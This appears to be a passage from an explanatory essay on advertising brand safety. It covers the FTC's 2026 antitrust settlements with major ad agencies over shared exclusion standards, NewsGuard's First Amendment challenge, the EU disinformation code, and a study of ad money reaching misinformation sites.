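On 15 April 2026, less than three weeks after Boyle's ruling on X, the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu in the Fort Worth division of the same federal court. X had alleged a conspiracy among its customers, but this suit alleged one among rivals that sell the same service. Agencies compete for advertisers' business partly through their strategies for avoiding bad placements. The FTC alleged that the agencies stopped competing on those strategies when they agreed on a common minimum standard, and that their clients missed out on better and cheaper protection as a result. Unlike private plaintiffs such as X, the FTC doesn't have to show antitrust injury.

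The plaintiff accepts in its complaint that brand safety matters to advertisers and that they reasonably avoid pornography and terrorism. It objects to the agencies deciding jointly what to avoid, particularly in news and politics.

As evidence that the agencies would otherwise have competed, the FTC cites a "scorecard" that Omnicom described in late 2017 for weighing each client's risk against its costs. As evidence of secrecy, it cites an October 2021 email in which GARM's head told the agencies and others that the first rule of Fight Club is not to talk about Fight Club. The line is a joke from a film, but the work it referred to was on a published industry standard.

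The agencies would have had defenses at a trial. In late 2019, more than a year after the APB published its floor, Publicis was preparing a brand safety guidebook because WPP had published one, and an executive wanted to share it only with staff and clients. The FTC cites this as a sign of the agencies' natural urge to compete, but it also suggests that the floor had not stopped them from competing. The framework let each advertiser choose its risk tier. The complaint does not name a client that wanted to advertise on content below the floor and was refused.

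A shared definition can even help competition, because a client can compare two agencies' safety records only if both agencies count the same things. The FTC anticipated this argument and said that any such benefit was smaller than the harm, or that the agencies could have achieved it without an agreement. It also worried that the agencies would resume coordinating. Four days after GARM closed, GroupM told business partners that it would keep following GARM's standards. In October 2024 a trade association executive wrote that the associations would wait until after the election "to see where the political chips fall".

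The three agencies settled on the day the FTC sued, so no judge weighed these arguments. WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC reports that one commissioner voted for the action and another, Mark Meador, took no part.

### What the orders forbid

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP from agreeing with another agency to restrict buying from any US publisher because of its news or its political or social commentary. WPP also may not use its own lists, or anyone's ratings, to direct clients' spending based on political or ideological viewpoint (including judgments that reporting is "misinformation" or biased), adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party, or commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

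| Reason for excluding a US site | Can WPP use its own list? | Can WPP use a list a client expressly asks for? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or pirated films | Yes | Yes |
| A low score from a service that rates journalism | No | Yes |
| Reporting that WPP considers misinformation | No | Yes |
| The site's politics | No | Yes |
| The owner's record on DEI | No | Yes |

Under the order, WPP can still keep a general list of piracy sites or made-for-advertising sites, but it can't offer one client's political list to another, so each client that wants such a list has to ask for it. MediaPost's *FTC Targets Brand Safety Under Guise Of Fighting 'Censorship'* describes the rule more broadly than the order's text does, as a ban on all lists except those made at a client's direction.

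It is unclear how the order applies to the content that started the 2017 crisis. The order defines political and ideological viewpoints to include those expressed "in any content or by any person". A neo-Nazi video expresses an ideological viewpoint, so on a literal reading WPP might need a client's express instruction to exclude it because of that viewpoint. The FTC is unlikely to pursue an agency for excluding Combat 18 content, given what its complaint accepts about terrorism. But an agency's lawyers have to advise on the order's text, and the cautious advice would be to get the client's instruction in writing.

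The order lasts ten years. For the first five, WPP must file annual reports and employ a monitor to check its compliance. The monitor can take complaints from outsiders, including publishers who think an agency has excluded them for their politics. The FTC's chairman can end the monitoring early.

The court approved the orders for all three agencies. Omnicom and IPG had accepted a similar order in September 2025 as a condition of their $13.5 billion merger, with five years of monitoring, according to PPC Land. The FTC sued Havas on 30 June 2026, and the court approved Havas's settlement too, which gave the FTC orders covering all six of the original groups.

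### NewsGuard's case

The orders are a particular problem for NewsGuard because an agency that applied its ratings by default would be relying on a third party's standards of journalism. The company says the FTC is punishing it for its opinions. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, in May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, journalistic materials and communications, some dating back to 2018. NewsGuard asked the FTC to withdraw the demand, then sued on 6 February 2026. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) calls the Omnicom condition a "blacklist".

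NewsGuard argues that the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. On this view, an agency is free to refuse to fund a site, but a regulator that forbids the agency to consult a rating is censoring the rater. The FTC considers the agencies' conduct private censorship, but its legal claim rests on antitrust law, which can forbid companies to agree on something each may do alone. That argument is strong against a secret agreement among rivals but weaker against the part of the orders that stops an agency acting alone from consulting NewsGuard.

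When NewsGuard challenged the FTC's demand for records, the agency assumed that some of NewsGuard's work was protected speech but rejected the retaliation claim. It said NewsGuard had not shown that the demand would deter an ordinary person from speaking or that its ratings had caused the demand. By contrast, in August 2025 a judge had found signs of retaliation in the FTC's investigation of Media Matters and temporarily blocked it.

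NewsGuard failed to get a similar injunction and appealed, as MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reports. A federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 6 October 2026. The judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

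It is hard to judge the harm because the orders bind agencies, and any advertiser can still hire NewsGuard. Its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, told MediaPost that brands now have to ask their agencies for this protection or buy it themselves. As examples of what they might miss, he cited a Pfizer ad on an article claiming that the US government created Lyme disease, and an Adobe ad on one claiming that vitamin B17 can treat cancer. Crovitz has a commercial interest in agencies offering his product by default, but few advertisers would defend these placements. An agency following the orders can't exclude those sites as misinformation until the client tells it to.

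### Europe asks for what the US orders restrict

In June 2022, the month GARM added misinformation to its floor, the European Commission issued a stronger version of its code of practice on disinformation. The code is voluntary and had 44 signatories by July 2024, including Google and Microsoft. Its first commitment is to cut off advertising money for disinformation; for example, advertisers should avoid placing ads next to it.

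The American orders apply only in the United States and do not cover WPP's foreign subsidiaries. WPP can therefore exclude misinformation sites by default from a campaign in Germany, but it needs the client's instruction to do the same in Texas.

In *Before & After*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether ad money had stopped reaching misinformation sites. They combined several published lists into one of 2,469 sites and looked for direct contracts between these sites and ad networks, the companies that sell the sites' ad space. Either side can make false entries in its public files, so the researchers counted a contract only when the site's ads.txt file and the network's list showed the same account. They could compare 461 sites in December 2021 and January 2024, about six months before the new code and a year and a half after it.

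Google had direct contracts with 51% fewer of these sites in 2024, the ad network Lijit with 43% fewer and Amazon with 37% fewer. The other six of the nine largest networks had dropped 5.4% at most. But the networks had mostly dropped sites with few visitors. Among the least-visited fifth, 96% no longer had a contract with Google. Almost nothing had changed among the most popular sites, though Amazon and Microsoft worked with more of them than before.

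A network that wants to report progress has an incentive to drop tiny sites, since dropping a hundred of them improves the count and costs hardly any revenue. The pattern may also have a more innocent explanation, because the researchers sorted sites by their January 2024 traffic, after the change. A site whose owner had lost interest would have lost both its visitors and its ad contracts by then, whatever Google did.

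The study had no comparison group of reliable sites, so it can't show what the code caused. The researchers say they wanted to know instead whether the sites still had ads. Automated browsers posing as users in the Netherlands, Greece and the United States found ads on 392 sites, including ads from 23 Fortune 500 companies. Google had served ads on 272 of these sites (69%) and Microsoft on 35.

These figures don't prove that Google or Microsoft broke the code. The code concerns disinformation, meaning deliberate deception, while the list covers sites that publish false claims for any reason. Some sites were on it because a rating service gave them low credibility and called their factual record "mixed". Google could sincerely disagree about many of them, but that would not explain why the sites it kept were so often the popular ones.

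### Who decides what is unsafe

In the United States, each advertiser now formally decides whether to avoid a site for its politics or its accuracy. This is easier for a company like JPMorgan Chase, which had staff check 12,000 sites by hand, than for a smaller one. Someone at the smaller company has to know that the agency no longer excludes sites on these grounds by default, choose a rating service or write a list, and tell the agency to use it. Most of the executives and managers in Ahmad and colleagues' survey wanted to know whether their ads had appeared on misinformation sites, but few signed up to learn how to avoid them.

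If the client gives no instructions, the protection comes mainly from companies that the orders don't cover. The orders exclude purchases made by demand-side platforms, and WPP can still work with a technology provider with its own exclusion policies. Google's three grades of content, Meta's filter and DoubleVerify's categories all remain available. A single company controls each of these, so the FTC has no agreement among rivals to challenge. But Google and Meta also earn money from the ads they approve. Agencies have conflicts of interest too, though at least the advertiser is their client.

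The FTC also has some influence over the clients' choices. The order expressly permits clients to request exclusion lists for political reasons, but WPP must report to the FTC each year how many times each publisher appears on those lists, and clients know this when they request one.
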